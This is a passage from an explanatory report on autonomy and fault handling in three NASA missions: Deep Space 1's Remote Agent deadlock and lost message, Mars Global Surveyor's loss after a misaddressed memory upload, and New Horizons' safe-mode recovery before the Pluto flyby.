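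The developers built several displays for this telemetry. The simplest listed each event record on its own line and showed how long ago the last packet had arrived. The packets were numbered, so the display could mark missing ones in a different colour. Another display showed a diagram of the spacecraft with each component coloured by its condition. To get those conditions, the team ran a copy of Livingstone on the ground, which worked out the agent's full estimate of the spacecraft's state from the few values in the telemetry.

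The team also produced a predicted-events file, which listed the agent's planned activities and the commands it would issue for them. The file was meant to ensure that the right specialists were at their consoles at the right time, since nobody could say precisely when the agent would act. Such a list also helps engineers notice when the agent has failed to send a command, because unsent commands don't appear in any event record.

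A display called ExecView showed the plan as a set of timelines and coloured each activity according to whether it was still to come, in progress, complete or overdue. When an activity started or finished at an unexpected time, ExecView moved the later ones to match. But each event record reported only a change, so its meaning depended on earlier records, and ExecView could not handle gaps. When packets went missing during the flight, it inferred the plan's progress incorrectly. For example, if the record of an activity's end was lost, the display could keep showing the activity as unfinished and shift everything scheduled after it.

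A controller who relied on ExecView alone could therefore have been surprised by something that never happened. The simple list was safer because it showed the gaps and left the interpretation to people. Bernard and colleagues reported that the only highly valuable ground tools were those that displayed or interpreted data in the most obvious way. They blamed the late development of most of the tools, which left many poorly integrated.

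### The planner searches differently

Of the agent's three parts, the spacecraft team was least comfortable with the planner. To reassure them, the developers ran an identical copy on the ground that could follow the onboard planner through its telemetry. The planner needed information from the navigation and attitude software, so the developers connected the copy to a testbed that ran the spacecraft's real flight software with simulated hardware. On 16 May, the day before the experiment, they rehearsed the first plan on this testbed under what they believed were flight conditions.

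They followed both planners on a graph that plotted the depth of the search against the number of steps taken. Each planner started with an incomplete plan and added one decision at a time. When it reached a dead end, it backtracked, returning to the most recent decision and trying something else. A planner that never backtracks produces a straight diagonal line. One that backtracks heavily keeps returning to the same depth as the number of steps climbs, and if this continues for long, it is unlikely to finish in time.

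At 11:04 a.m. Pacific time on 17 May, telemetry confirmed that Remote Agent had started. Soon afterwards, the line for the onboard planner bent away from the diagonal because the planner was backtracking much more than its twin had in the rehearsal. The developers believed conditions on board were practically identical to those on the ground, so they saw no reason for the difference.

In the last few months of preparation, the developers had found several cases where the planner worked correctly but could not find a plan within its time limit. Cutting the test from six days to two had made this worse by removing the slack between activities. One failure depended on the combination of how long the engine took to start, how soon the next period for taking pictures began, and how long the first turn took, but the automatic tests had covered only pairs of values. The developers then redesigned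 the two-day scenario to avoid such conflicts and checked it with 88 further cases. Their analysis suggested that the planner would still fail at about 0.5% of possible start times.

This time the planner finished, and its plan was correct. The developers later traced the difference to a file that listed asteroids for the navigation pictures. The spacecraft's copy differed from the testbed's, so the onboard planner had been solving a slightly different problem. In Andre and Degani's terms, the developers had a nearly perfect model of the planner but wrong information about its current state.

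Bernard and colleagues present the episode as a demonstration that the planner could cope with last-minute changes to its goals. That is fair, since the planner produced a valid plan for a set of asteroids that nobody had tried. The episode also shows that a twin can be misleading, because identical software guarantees identical behaviour only if the data match too, and nobody had noticed that one file differed.

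The developers felt uneasy as soon as the graph showed a departure from their rehearsal, even though they had been asking mission teams to accept a spacecraft whose exact behaviour nobody could predict. They described their discomfort as "a surprising mirror of the objections of the critics of autonomy".

They concluded that people could stop expecting complete predictability. They argued that although the combination of pictures was new, the planner had used the same kind of problem-solving for each picture in tests, so confidence in the parts could support confidence in the whole. Two failures weaken this argument. The failure that depended on three quantities had come from a combination that tests of pairs could not reliably detect. The next morning, two parts of the executive that had worked together in thousands of ground runs halted the experiment. Later missions dealt with unpredictability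 partly by planning for a range of outcomes.

### The engine that stayed on

The rest of Monday went as planned. The operations team had arranged false sensor readings that made the camera seem stuck on. Remote Agent tried several times to switch it off, then made a new plan that allowed for the extra power the camera would use. It turned the spacecraft to photograph the asteroids, which made communication with Earth impossible for a while, then turned the spacecraft again and started the ion engine.

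At about 7 a.m. on Tuesday 18 May, the engineers noticed that the agent had not commanded the engine to shut down. They could detect the agent's error of omission only because they knew when the shutdown was due. The event records quickly showed that Remote Agent was still running, that it had not abandoned its plan, and that more than one command had failed to go out. The engineers therefore believed, correctly, that it had stopped carrying out the plan in some way they had not foreseen, but they did not yet know why.

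Rayman explains that the spacecraft was safe and healthy, so the team avoided doing anything that might destroy evidence. The executive could still accept low-level commands, which the engineers first used to query the agent's state, and some of the answers gave clues to the fault. Unlike the pilot flying Asiana Flight 214, the Deep Space 1 team had time to look for the cause before reacting.

They had that time because the harm was slow to develop. The main harm from waiting was probably unplanned thrust, which mattered because the project had capped thrusting to keep the spacecraft on course for its asteroid. The unplanned thrust was limited because Remote Agent had issued a back-up shutdown command when it started the engine, and this command eventually turned the engine off.

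SpaceDaily's *Bug In Deep Space Infects HAL* (1999), which reprinted a JPL status report, reports that controllers sent the command to stop the experiment at 4:10 p.m. They had noticed the problem nine hours and ten minutes earlier. Round-trip light time accounts for less than 14 minutes of that delay, so nearly all of it was work on the ground, much of which the team had chosen to do before acting.

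JPL's account of the experiment gave the agent much of the credit for the diagnosis. It quoted Nicola Muscettola, one of the developers, praising Remote Agent for "providing a list of possible reasons for the bug". The technical papers, which he co-wrote, describe people sending queries and interpreting the results. Remote Agent supplied the evidence, but nothing in these accounts suggests that it recognised that its own executive was stuck. Livingstone's models covered hardware such as switches, valves and sensors, all of which was working.

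### How two threads stopped each other

According to Nayak and colleagues, by late afternoon on Tuesday the developers had traced the problem to a missing critical section in the executive's code, a stretch of code that one thread can finish without interference from another. The next day, JPL referred only to a probable cause, and Rayman wrote that the team believed it understood the problem.

Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, published the faulty code with the names changed. Two threads depended on signals from each other. Each would do some work, signal the other and then sleep until the other signalled back. A signal woke the receiving thread if it was asleep and added one to a counter, which was meant to catch signals that arrived while that thread was busy. Before going to sleep, a thread compared the counter with the value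 it had noted earlier, and if the counter had gone up, it skipped the sleep and kept working.

The flaw was that the processor could switch threads between the comparison and the sleep. The table below shows what happens if it does, using invented counter values.

| Step | Thread A | Thread B | Counter | Value A noted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compares the two values, finds them equal and is about to sleep | Has not yet signalled | 7 | 7 |
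| 2 | Paused just before sleeping | Signals A, but A is not asleep, so the signal wakes nothing | 8 | 7 |
| 3 | Still paused | Has no new signal from A, so goes to sleep | 8 | 7 |
| 4 | Resumes where it stopped and goes to sleep without comparing again | Asleep | 8 | 7 |

After step 4, the threads are deadlocked, each waiting for a signal that only the other can send. This would not have happened if B had signalled a moment earlier, when A would have found that the counter had risen and stayed awake, or a moment later, when A would already have been asleep and the signal would have woken it. This is a race, because the result depends on which thread acts first. Putting the comparison and the sleep inside one critical section prevents the deadlock, because B's signal then has to come either before both or after both.

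The other threads were unaffected, which fits what the engineers saw. The agent appeared to be running, and its executive could still respond to low-level commands, but it no longer moved from one planned activity to the next.

JPL reported that the developers had run the program about 3,000 times on Earth without meeting the bug. Havelund and colleagues add that it did not appear in over 300 hours of testing on JPL's flight testbed. Those tests were poorly suited to finding it because testers could choose the goals, the faults and the time of each fault, but could not control when the processor switched threads. That depends on the operating system and whatever else is running, so repeating a scenario on the same testbed may produce much the same timing each time. Much of the testing also took place on cheaper machines with simulated spacecraft responses, where the software could skip idle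 periods. Tests that varied the mission thoroughly could therefore leave thread timing almost unexplored. Bernard and colleagues acknowledged that they had concentrated on checking the spacecraft models and had tested the underlying programs largely as a side effect.

Model checking, which examines every possible order of events in a simplified version of the software, could have found the bug. In 1997, Havelund's group at Ames had applied it to part of the executive and found five errors. One followed the same pattern as the flight deadlock, and the group recommended a critical section to fix it. But the group was evaluating the method and did not have the resources to check the whole executive. After the study ended, the developers made the same mistake in code that nobody had checked, and that code failed in flight.

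On the Friday after the deadlock, the developers gave the group the executive's source code and challenged them to find the fault. Some members picked out about 700 suspicious lines. The others built a model from these, and on Sunday morning the model checker reported the deadlock, which thousands of runs had missed. The test was not entirely blind, because the group had heard that the failure involved communication between the planner and the executive, and members of both teams recognised the pattern from 1997.

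### A new test without the patch

The experiment had met an estimated 70% of its objectives when it stopped. That night the developers wrote a patch for the bug and designed a new six-hour scenario to cover the remaining objectives. They built the scenario and tested it with the patch in about ten hours. They could do this so quickly because they only had to specify new goals and simulated faults, and the agent would work out the commands. Pandu Nayak, one of its managers, told JPL that a ground team would have needed days to make a new plan.

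On Wednesday the project accepted the scenario but refused the patch, so Remote Agent would fly again on Friday with a known bug in its executive. Nayak and colleagues write that the project refused the patch because it had not been tested enough. They add that experience on the ground testbeds suggested the deadlock was very unlikely to recur within six hours.

That second argument had a weakness, because tests on the ground testbeds had also suggested that the first deadlock would not happen. Flight and testbed together had produced one deadlock in about 320 hours. If a deadlock is equally likely in every hour of running, the chance of another within six hours would be roughly 2%. But if the testbeds were a poor guide to timing in flight, the only relevant record was one deadlock in the first 20 hours on the spacecraft, and the chance would be about a quarter.

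Refusing the patch was still reasonable, even at the higher figure. The engineers could recognize another deadlock and stop the agent with a single command, and they had written and tested a contingency procedure that would achieve most of the remaining objectives even if the deadlock recurred. The patch, however, could have failed in ways that nobody had thought of. It changed how threads waited for each other in the part of the agent that issued commands, and such a change can easily introduce a new deadlock while removing an old one.

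One night of testing could not have shown that the patch worked, because the unpatched software had also passed every test. The testbed that the developers used overnight had simulated hardware. On one of the more realistic testbeds, which had spare flight hardware, they had managed only ten tests in four weeks. Model checking might have provided better evidence, but Havelund's group did not receive the code until Friday, the day of the new test.

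The decision also followed the developers' own practice. From January 1999, a board of senior members had reviewed every proposed change to Remote Agent, including bug fixes. It rejected 18 of 66 requests, including six of the last ten. The board reasoned that each fix turned a tested system into a partly untested one, so it was often safer to leave a known bug in place and choose scenarios that avoided it.

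### The message that never arrived

The six-hour scenario began on the morning of Friday 21 May, and the deadlock did not recur. Remote Agent handled all three simulated faults. It reset an electronics unit that seemed to have failed, attributed a strange reading to a faulty sensor rather than to the device it measured, and switched to another way of controlling the spacecraft's orientation when a thruster seemed stuck closed.

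However, the agent did not start the ion engine. Engineers on the ground saw that it had begun the start-up steps and then stopped commanding the engine, while the rest of the plan continued. They first believed that some supporting software had failed to confirm a change in the engine's state. Rayman and Nayak and colleagues both gave this explanation soon afterwards. Under this explanation, Remote Agent was right to stop because it had no confirmation that the previous step had worked.

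Bernard and colleagues later attributed the problem to a lost message. The engine had responded correctly, but a reading of its state disappeared somewhere between the flight software and the program that passed messages to Remote Agent. The flight software did not repeat the reading, so the agent's estimate of the engine's state stayed wrong. In effect, Remote Agent had a form of mode confusion about the engine. Stopping was a sensible response to the outdated information it had.

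ExecView had the same weakness on the ground. Both programs tracked the current state from reports of changes, so one missing report could leave their record of it wrong indefinitely. The developers knew Remote Agent was vulnerable to this. Sending the readings at regular intervals would have corrected the error at the next repeat, but they had considered that beyond the scope of the experiment.

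The mistake did no harm. The agent had already started the engine on its first run, so the team did not need another start to meet its objectives. The team reported meeting 100% of them. That figure is accurate, but it covers only a list of abilities to demonstrate, such as making a plan on board, replanning after a failure and accepting new goals from the ground. The list did not include running for two days without stopping, so neither the deadlock nor the lost message lowered the score.

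The telemetry included the messages between Remote Agent and the flight software, so the engineers almost immediately narrowed the fault to a single message that was either not sent or not received, but they never found out why.

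## Mars Global Surveyor, 2006: a loss reconstructed without the spacecraft

Engineers could query Deep Space 1 while it was stuck, but when Mars Global Surveyor failed in November 2006, its operators had only 13 minutes of telemetry. NASA had launched the orbiter ten years earlier to map Mars and had extended its mission four times because it kept working. JPL managed the mission, and Lockheed Martin, which had built the spacecraft, operated it from Denver. On 2 November the orbiter reported trouble with a solar array and then reported that it had stabilised, after which nobody received data from it again.

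The main account of the loss is NASA's *Mars Global Surveyor (MGS) Spacecraft Loss of Contact*, an internal review board's preliminary report, dated 13 April 2007. The board traced the loss to a command that operators sent five months before contact was lost, while correcting a discrepancy that did not matter.

### A correction sent to the wrong addresses

The orbiter had two redundant control systems that were supposed to store identical parameters. One parameter set the angle of the high-gain antenna, the dish that had to point at Earth, in contingency mode (the spacecraft's version of safe mode). The angle needed periodic updates, and in September 2005 the operators updated the two systems on separate occasions and entered the number with slightly different precision. The difference had no practical effect, but when a full memory readout later revealed it, the team decided to make the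 two copies match.

The team sent the correction in June 2006. The command wrote directly to the spacecraft's memory, so it had to include an address for each value, and the team gave the wrong addresses. The misplaced data disabled the limits on how far the solar arrays could turn. It also corrupted the antenna's pointing direction for contingency mode, which the team had been trying to correct.

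Nothing visible happened for five months because both mistakes were latent errors, which have no effect until particular conditions expose them. The antenna direction mattered only in contingency mode, and the missing limits mattered only if a command sent an array too far. Scientific American's *Human Error Caused Mars Global Surveyor Failure* reports the view of the board's chair, Dolly Perkins, that nothing obvious between June and November would have led anyone to the mistake. But a memory readout had already exposed the harmless mismatch, and another one after June would probably have exposed the harmful values too, if someone had compared them with the intended ones. According to Perkins, the operators did not have to double-check what they sent or test its effect on the spacecraft.

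The reasoning that led the Deep Space 1 review board to reject many bug fixes would also have favored leaving the mismatched antenna angles alone. One could argue for correcting them, since a backup system with different settings can cause trouble, but these two settings differed only in their precision.

### What the software registered and what was true

On 2 November the operators commanded the solar arrays to turn slightly away from the Sun to control their temperature. With the limits disabled, one array drove against its hard stop, the physical end of its travel. Fault protection registered a stuck gimbal (the pivot on which the array turns) and switched to a backup drive controller. The spacecraft then went into contingency mode.

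The spacecraft responded to a stuck array by turning itself until that array faced the Sun, while the other array tracked the Sun as usual. Tom Thorpe, the project manager at JPL, described this to reporters, and Spaceflight Now published his account on 21 November. This orientation put one of the orbiter's two batteries in direct sunlight, and it overheated. The power management software treated the high temperature as a sign of overcharging and cut off the charge, then did so again on each later orbit.

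The orbiter needed its batteries because it regularly passed through Mars's shadow, where its solar arrays produced no power. The other battery still charged, but not enough to carry the load the two normally shared. Both ran down, probably within 12 hours. Meanwhile, the antenna had moved to the corrupted contingency angle. The board found that the spacecraft was properly oriented to communicate, but its antenna pointed away from Earth.

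| Event | What the software registered | What was true |
|---|---|---|
| Operators command a new array angle | No limit to enforce | The angle was beyond the array's range |
| The array stops moving | Stuck gimbal | The array was against its hard stop |
| The spacecraft turns towards the Sun | A safe orientation, with no check on temperature | One battery was in direct sunlight |
| The battery overheats | Overcharged battery | The Sun had heated it, and it still needed charge |
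| The antenna moves to its contingency angle | Antenna pointing at Earth | Antenna pointing away from Earth |

In a cockpit mode error, the pilot misunderstands what the automation is doing, but the displays usually show the correct mode, as they showed HOLD on Asiana Flight 214. On Mars Global Surveyor, the spacecraft's onboard assessment of its own state was wrong, and nobody was in a position to see a more accurate one.

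The loss could have happened with every onboard rule working as designed. An array that won't move may have jammed or reached the end of its travel, and a hot battery may be overcharged or in sunlight. According to the board, the software assumed one cause for each symptom and acted on it. Livingstone, the diagnosis module on Deep Space 1, inferred faults from all the commands and readings together. That approach might have caught the gimbal error, since the array later turned freely on the backup drive. It would have caught the battery error only if its model had included sunlight on the battery.

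### Enough time, but no diagnosis

This rough timeline combines Spaceflight Now's two clock times for the evening of 2 November with the board's figures for the length of the contact and the life of the batteries. The last two rows are estimates, one based on a light time of at most 22 minutes and the other on counting the board's ten to twelve hours from the last contact.

| US Eastern time | Event |
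|---|---|
| 6:35 p.m. | The orbiter emerges from behind Mars and reports numerous alarms |
| About 6:48 p.m. | The 13-minute contact ends |
| 8:27 p.m. | The next expected signal does not arrive |
| By 8:49 p.m. | A command sent at 8:27 would have reached Mars |
| About 4:35 to 6:35 a.m. | The batteries are exhausted |

The alarms at 6:35 gave little warning of the loss. They showed that an array drive had stuck, that the spacecraft had switched to the backup, and that the array was now turning freely. NASA's board found no sign of immediate danger in this telemetry and judged that the operators had responded appropriately by calling in engineers at once. NASA JPL's *Report Reveals Likely Causes of Mars Spacecraft Loss* places the turn that exposed the battery after this last transmission, so the missed signal at 8:27 was the first evidence that the recovery had not lasted.

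At that point the ground had roughly eight to ten hours to act. Light time would have used up less than half an hour of that, so the ground could in principle have responded before the harm occurred. The operators sent many commands but got no answer. A rescue also required knowing what to correct, and no data that had reached Earth indicated a battery problem. The first public account of the battery failure came in January, so by that measure the ground work took over two months.

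It is also unclear whether any command got through. Thorpe said that in safe mode the orbiter would periodically turn to help a low-gain antenna receive instructions. This antenna covers a wider area of sky than the dish. Without a reply, the operators could not tell whether a command had failed to arrive or had arrived but not helped.

If the clock starts with the June upload, the time to harm was five months, and a second command could have repaired the damage in any of those months. The response-time formula counts the wait for the next contact because it assumes that this contact will reveal some trace of the error, but routine contacts may reveal no trace of a latent error.

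That night, just hours after the first alarms, the Deep Space Network recorded signals from the orbiter on radio science equipment, which was running on a pre-programmed schedule. The signals were too weak for the network's main receivers, and the team discovered the recording within a week. Had someone examined it immediately, the operators would have known that the spacecraft was still transmitting and might have suspected its antenna.

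The date of the faint signal is uncertain. The NASA release that Spaceflight Now posted on 8 November describes a weak signal, without data, received over four orbits on 5 November. On the board's timeline, the batteries had been dead for two days by then, and the board's report mentions only signals recorded within hours of the alarms. Perhaps 5 November was the day someone found the recording. Four orbits take about eight hours, which would fit within the orbiter's last ten to twelve hours. This is a guess, though, and the release also mentions hearing no further signal on later orbits that day. If the orbiter was transmitting on 5 November, the board's estimate of when the power failed is wrong.

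### The engineers repeat the software's mistake

For several weeks, engineers accepted the diagnosis of the spacecraft's fault protection, that a solar array was stuck. According to the November release, the faint signal's frequency indicated that the orbiter had entered safe mode. Engineers concluded that the orbiter had then turned to point the stuck array at the Sun, which left it poorly oriented for communication. Thorpe told reporters that they believed the array had jammed while the orbiter was behind Mars, where the arrays normally rewind through about 200 degrees.

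This was a reasonable theory, and the array had a history of problems. Thorpe said it had deployed very hard after launch and probably broken a damper arm. The mission then took about an extra year to reach its mapping orbit, because engineers worried about the strength of the array as the spacecraft dipped into the atmosphere to slow down. He acknowledged that the old damage might be unrelated to the new fault, but it made a stuck array easy to believe, and the telemetry seemed to confirm it. The alarm that reached Denver already contained a wrong conclusion about the fault. The board later criticised the telemetry for giving the ground too little data on what had caused the initial fault.

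Unlike the Asiana investigators, who had wreckage and two recorders, the orbiter's engineers had no spacecraft to examine. Attempts to photograph it from NASA's Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter and the European Space Agency's Mars Express began on 14 November and failed. By 21 November the operators had sent more than 800 commands "in the blind", as Spaceflight Now put it. The next day they tried to make the orbiter transmit to Opportunity, a rover on the surface, but the rover received no signal, according to NASA JPL's *NASA's Mars Global Surveyor May Be at Mission's End* (2006). NASA ended its recovery efforts on 28 January 2007.

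### Finding the cause in the command history

The investigators did have a record of their own actions. An engineer at Lockheed Martin identified the June upload during a fault analysis. The preliminary report does not set out the steps of that analysis, list the causes it rejected or mention a simulation, but the reasoning is fairly easy to follow. If engineers know which addresses a command wrote to and what the software keeps there, they can work out which parameters changed. They can then infer the consequences from the spacecraft's design. Operators do the same forecasting before they send a command, but the engineers did it months later, when they already knew the outcome.

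The corrupted parameters explain more than a jammed array does. In November Thorpe had said that controllers should have been able to regain contact even if the orbiter was in safe mode, and that he was puzzled by their failure to reach its low-gain transmitter. The misdirected dish explains why they received nothing from the main antenna, and dead batteries would explain the lack of a low-gain signal after the first night. The preliminary report does not address the low-gain transmitter while the orbiter still had power.

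John McNamee, a deputy manager of the Mars programme at JPL, gave a meeting of scientists most of this explanation on 9 January 2007 and asked them to treat it as preliminary. NASA announced its review board the next day. The board began work after a favoured theory was already public, which may have made it harder to give the others equal attention. Doug McCuistion, who directed the programme at NASA headquarters, told SpaceNews that the board would examine several scenarios, including the upload and a problem with the solar array itself, and that the actual cause might never be known.

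The board called the June upload the "likely" cause but gave no probability. Its confidence should vary between steps in the causal chain. Operators could check on the ground whether data went to the wrong addresses, because they had written and sent the command themselves. The alarms of 2 November fit a solar array at its hard stop. There is no direct evidence that the battery overheated, because the orbiter sent no data after it turned. That conclusion and the estimate of ten to twelve hours rest on the geometry of the contingency orientation and the rules in the power software.

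The evidence can't exclude another failure in the ten-year-old spacecraft during the hours after its last transmission, or a real jam behind Mars in addition to the false one. But the spacecraft's array limits were already disabled and its emergency antenna was misdirected, which is enough to explain the loss without a separate cause.

NASA lost another Mars orbiter, MAVEN, after it passed behind the planet on 6 December 2025 with every subsystem apparently working and did not resume contact. NASA reported in June 2026 that a brief fragment of telemetry in Deep Space Network recordings showed the spacecraft in safe mode and spinning unusually fast. Shah (2026), in *NASA Ends MAVEN Mars Mission After Six Months of Silence*, gives the rate as 2.7 turns a minute and says that the spin deprived the spacecraft of solar power until its batteries drained. The Mars Global Surveyor board had a command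 history that suggested how the spacecraft failed, but no measurement of its condition afterward. MAVEN's investigators have such a measurement, but they had not publicly explained the spin by late October, when Exame's *Nasa depende de sondas de até 25 anos para explorar Marte* (2026) reported that NASA still expected to publish a report within the year.

### What the board wanted changed

Perkins called the June mistake a "computer error" in JPL's release, and Scientific American called it human error in its headline. The board mainly faulted the procedures, which the team had followed but which were inadequate to catch the mistake. JPL reported two of the recommendations that the board was finalising for other missions, which were to review all non-routine changes to stored data more thoroughly before uploading them and to check contingency modes for the risk of overheating. The full report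 contained ten key recommendations, according to the abstract of NASA's *Lessons Learned* (2007).

A stricter review of the upload could have stopped the sequence, since a reviewer checking the addresses would have had a good chance of noticing the error. But the recommendation covers only "non-routine" changes, and the *Lessons Learned* abstract describes the fatal command as a routine memory load. Unless a mission defines "non-routine" carefully, an operator can skip the review because a correction seems trivial. Reading the memory back after every direct write would avoid this problem, because it doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of the risk.

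Reviewing contingency modes addresses a different cause of the loss. The safety response did not check that the spacecraft's new orientation was thermally safe, so it could have overheated a battery after a genuine jam as well. Engineers could have found this weakness on the ground at any time in the previous ten years, without knowing about the June upload. Fixing it might have kept the orbiter working for longer than 12 hours. The misdirected antenna would still have prevented it from reporting its condition, but the operators would have had days or weeks to work through possible causes and send commands.

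The board also found that the mission should have periodically checked that its control parameters still suited the spacecraft's current state. Such an audit would have helped only if it fell between June and November. An audit alone is also not enough, since the earlier readout revealed a real discrepancy and correcting it caused the loss. Whoever makes a correction needs to audit the memory again afterwards.

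The role of budget and staffing in the loss is harder to judge. The fourth mission extension had begun on 1 October, a month before the failure, according to SpaceRef's *NASA Loses Contact With Mars Global Surveyor* (2006), and NASA had cut staff and budgets as the mission aged. The board found no direct evidence that the cuts caused the failure, but considered that they can inherently increase risk. It also noted that nobody had assessed the risks of staff turnover, and that training was good for some operations jobs but not all.

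Fuk Li, who managed JPL's Mars exploration programme, said that operators of newer spacecraft sent higher-level commands and left the onboard computer to find its own data. This removes the chance of typing a wrong address, but operators then rely on the software to find the right one, so they still need a way to check what it changed.

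## New Horizons, 2015: a computer switch the ground learned of hours later

The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) in Maryland built New Horizons, the first mission to Pluto, and operates it for NASA. The spacecraft left Earth in January 2006 and could not stop at Pluto, so it would pass once, on 14 July 2015, whether or not its instruments were working. On 4 July it went into safe mode. Unlike Mars Global Surveyor, which never regained contact after entering safe mode, New Horizons had its signal back 77 minutes after operators lost it. They then had less than three days to prepare it for the flyby, and each command took nearly nine hours to send and confirm.

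### Two ordinary jobs at the same time

For the nine days around the flyby, New Horizons would follow a single list of commands, which the team called the core sequence. Alice Bowman, who managed the mission's operations, recounts in *New Horizons Mission Operations and Encounter Planning* (2023) that the team started developing the sequence seven years before the flyby and built 20 versions of it.

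The spacecraft ran on its main computer and carried a backup. The team wanted a copy of the core sequence in each computer's flash memory. It loaded the backup's copy on 3 July and began sending the main computer's copy at 4:21 a.m. US Eastern time on 4 July. The main computer was also compressing older data to free space on the spacecraft's recorder. This data included 63 pictures of Pluto, according to *How NASA's Mission to Pluto Was Nearly Lost*, an excerpt in Nautilus from a book by the mission's leader, Alan Stern, and the astrobiologist David Grinspoon.

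The main computer could not compress data and write the sequence to flash at the same time. New Horizons's fault protection software consists of about 170 rules, according to *The New Horizons Spacecraft* (Hersman, Rogers and colleagues, 2023). When it stopped detecting the main computer's heartbeat, it switched to the backup computer and put the spacecraft into safe mode. New Horizons stopped its observations and began spinning at five revolutions a minute, with no command sequence running.

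The trouble-free load on 3 July did not reveal the conflict, because it went to the computer that was not running the spacecraft. The team had also rehearsed the flyby on the spacecraft in 2012 and 2013, but the conflict arose during preparations for the flyby.

On 5 July NASA announced that the spacecraft had no hardware or software fault and blamed a "hard-to-detect timing flaw" in its commands. That description is fair, but it attributes the error to the ground team. Each job was harmless alone, and neither the team's checks nor the onboard software stopped the jobs from overlapping. Deep Space 1's deadlock also depended on the timing of two processes that had each worked many times before.

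### The same events at the spacecraft and on Earth

A radio signal took about 4 hours 25 minutes to travel one way. Both columns of the table use US Eastern time. All but the last two Earth times come from Bowman's paper, and the spacecraft times are adjusted for the signal's travel time.

| Event | At the spacecraft | On Earth |
|---|---|---|
| Upload to the main computer begins | Arrives 8:46 a.m., 4 July | Sent 4:21 a.m.; first receipt seen 1:10 p.m. |
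| Switch to the backup computer | 9:29 a.m., 4 July | Signal disappears 1:54 p.m. |
| Backup computer's signal | Leaves 10:46 a.m., 4 July | Arrives 3:11 p.m. |
| First recovery commands | Arrive 8:05 a.m., 5 July | Sent 3:40 a.m. |
| Return to the main computer | By 10:18 p.m., 5 July | Confirmed 2:43 a.m., 6 July |
| First confirmation after the stop in spinning | 5:56 a.m., 7 July | 10:21 a.m. |
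| Core sequence begins | 8:00 a.m., 7 July | 12:24 p.m. |

Accounts differ on a few of these times. NASA's *New Horizons Team Responds to Spacecraft Anomaly*, released on the day of the anomaly, has the signal returning at 3:15 p.m. rather than 3:11. For the start of the core sequence on 7 July, CBS News gives 12:24 p.m. and Spaceflight Now's *New Horizons back in business after weekend scare* (2015) gives 12:34. Bowman's paper gives 12:00 spacecraft time, which is Universal Time, or 8:00 a.m. in Maryland. Adding the light time to the Maryland time gives 12:24 or 12:25 p.m., so the CBS figure is almost certainly the earliest time anyone on Earth could have seen that the sequence had started.

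By 10:46 a.m., New Horizons had switched to its backup computer, entered safe mode and resumed transmitting. No one on Earth knew that anything was wrong until about three hours later, when the screens in Maryland went blank.

The table also suggests that part of the upload was lost. It took two hours to send, so its last commands left Earth at about 6:20 a.m. and would have reached the spacecraft at about 10:45. The switch happened at 9:29, when more than half of the upload was still on its way. Switching computers also reversed the polarity of the radio signal that the spacecraft expected from Earth, so it probably did not receive the rest. Signal delay made this kind of mode error possible, because the ground had finished sending the upload about three hours before the switch.

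### Working out why the signal had stopped

The team first suspected equipment on Earth. Bowman told Stern and Grinspoon that nine times out of ten, a lost signal means a problem at the ground station. Engineers at the Canberra antenna site checked their configuration and found nothing wrong.

The remaining possibility was a problem with the spacecraft. At its speed, a grain-sized particle could have destroyed it, but it was still millions of miles from Pluto, and the project manager, Glen Fountain, said a collision would have been "extraordinarily bad luck". The Independent's *How Nasa's New Horizon got over its 'Apollo 13' moment*, which reprints a Washington Post report, describes two likelier explanations. The main computer might have restarted itself, as it had a few times before, or the fault protection might have switched to the backup, which had never happened in flight.

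The last telemetry before the signal was lost showed the main computer doing two demanding jobs at once, which suggested that it had overloaded and the spacecraft had switched to its backup. Brian Bauer, the engineer who had coded the spacecraft's automatic recovery, told Bowman that if this was the cause, a signal from the backup computer would arrive in 60 to 90 minutes. The backup transmitted at a slightly different frequency and data rate, so the team had the Canberra antenna search at those settings. It found the signal 77 minutes after the loss.

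This was a good test because it did not require sending a command to New Horizons and waiting nearly nine hours for a reply. If Bauer was right, the signal he predicted was already most of the way to Earth.

The signal confirmed the switch but not the reason for it. Engineers later analyzed the telemetry from before and after the silence and traced the switch to the missing heartbeat. The former main computer was healthy when they checked it on 5 July, which fits an overload better than a breakdown.

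A missing heartbeat shows that a computer has stopped responding, but not why. On Mars Global Surveyor, the software's response to a hot battery was right only if the battery was overcharged. New Horizons's rule of switching to a healthy backup when the heartbeat stopped was safer because it is a reasonable response whether the main computer has broken down or is too busy, although switching unnecessarily wasted time.

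### Three round trips before the deadline

After the signal returned, the team had nearly 65 hours until the core sequence was due to start on board. A signal could make seven round trips in that time, but the team also had to write and test each set of commands and allow time for it to run. Bowman reports that this left room for four round trips, of which the team planned to use three and keep one as margin. Stern and Grinspoon say that only three fitted, presumably because they leave out the margin.

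A review board met at 4 p.m. on 4 July and approved a detailed plan at about 10:30 p.m. The first recovery commands left at 3:40 a.m. the next day and reached the spacecraft 22 hours 36 minutes after the computer switch. Even at Pluto's distance, work on the ground took up most of that time, and light time accounted for 8 hours 50 minutes, or 39%.

The recovery had three steps:

1. **Restore normal communications.** Safe mode uses a slow data rate, and returning to the normal one made the link about 100 times faster. Confirmation arrived around midday on 5 July.
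2. **Return to the main computer.** The team had never done this in flight. It knew the main computer better than the backup, and the core sequence expected to run on it.
3. **Rebuild the flyby configuration.** The switch had erased the flyby files from the main computer, including supporting files that the team had been sending since December. The team had to send them all again, stop the spin and clear space on the recorder.

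The board met again at 4 p.m. on 5 July and decided to take the second step. If 2:43 a.m. is when the confirmation reached Earth, the command must have left before 6 p.m., less than two hours after the meeting began. The team must therefore have prepared the procedure while still checking whether the main computer was healthy.

The engineers tested every step on a simulator built from copies of the spacecraft's hardware. They had two, because the project had built a second in 2008 from leftover parts. Stern and Grinspoon write that the recovery would have taken days longer with only one. Nobody can check that, but the signal's travel time was fixed, so running tests in parallel was one of the few ways to shorten the schedule.

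Sources disagree about the date of the last step, taking the spacecraft out of its spin. Bowman's paper puts it at about 9:30 a.m., apparently on 6 July. The Independent puts it on the morning of Tuesday 7 July and says that it required a planned blackout of an hour and a quarter, which ended at 10:21 a.m. Stern and Grinspoon also write that the work finished on 7 July.

On that later date, the core sequence should already have been running for more than two hours when the signal came back at 10:21 a.m. The good news was about the spacecraft's state at 5:56 a.m., and a correction sent at once would have arrived at about 2:45 p.m., so the team had to get the last step right without seeing the result first.

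### How close the mission came to losing the flyby

At a briefing on 6 July, Stern called the anomaly a "speed bump". He later told the Washington Post that, in terms of mission success and urgency, it was "our Apollo 13".

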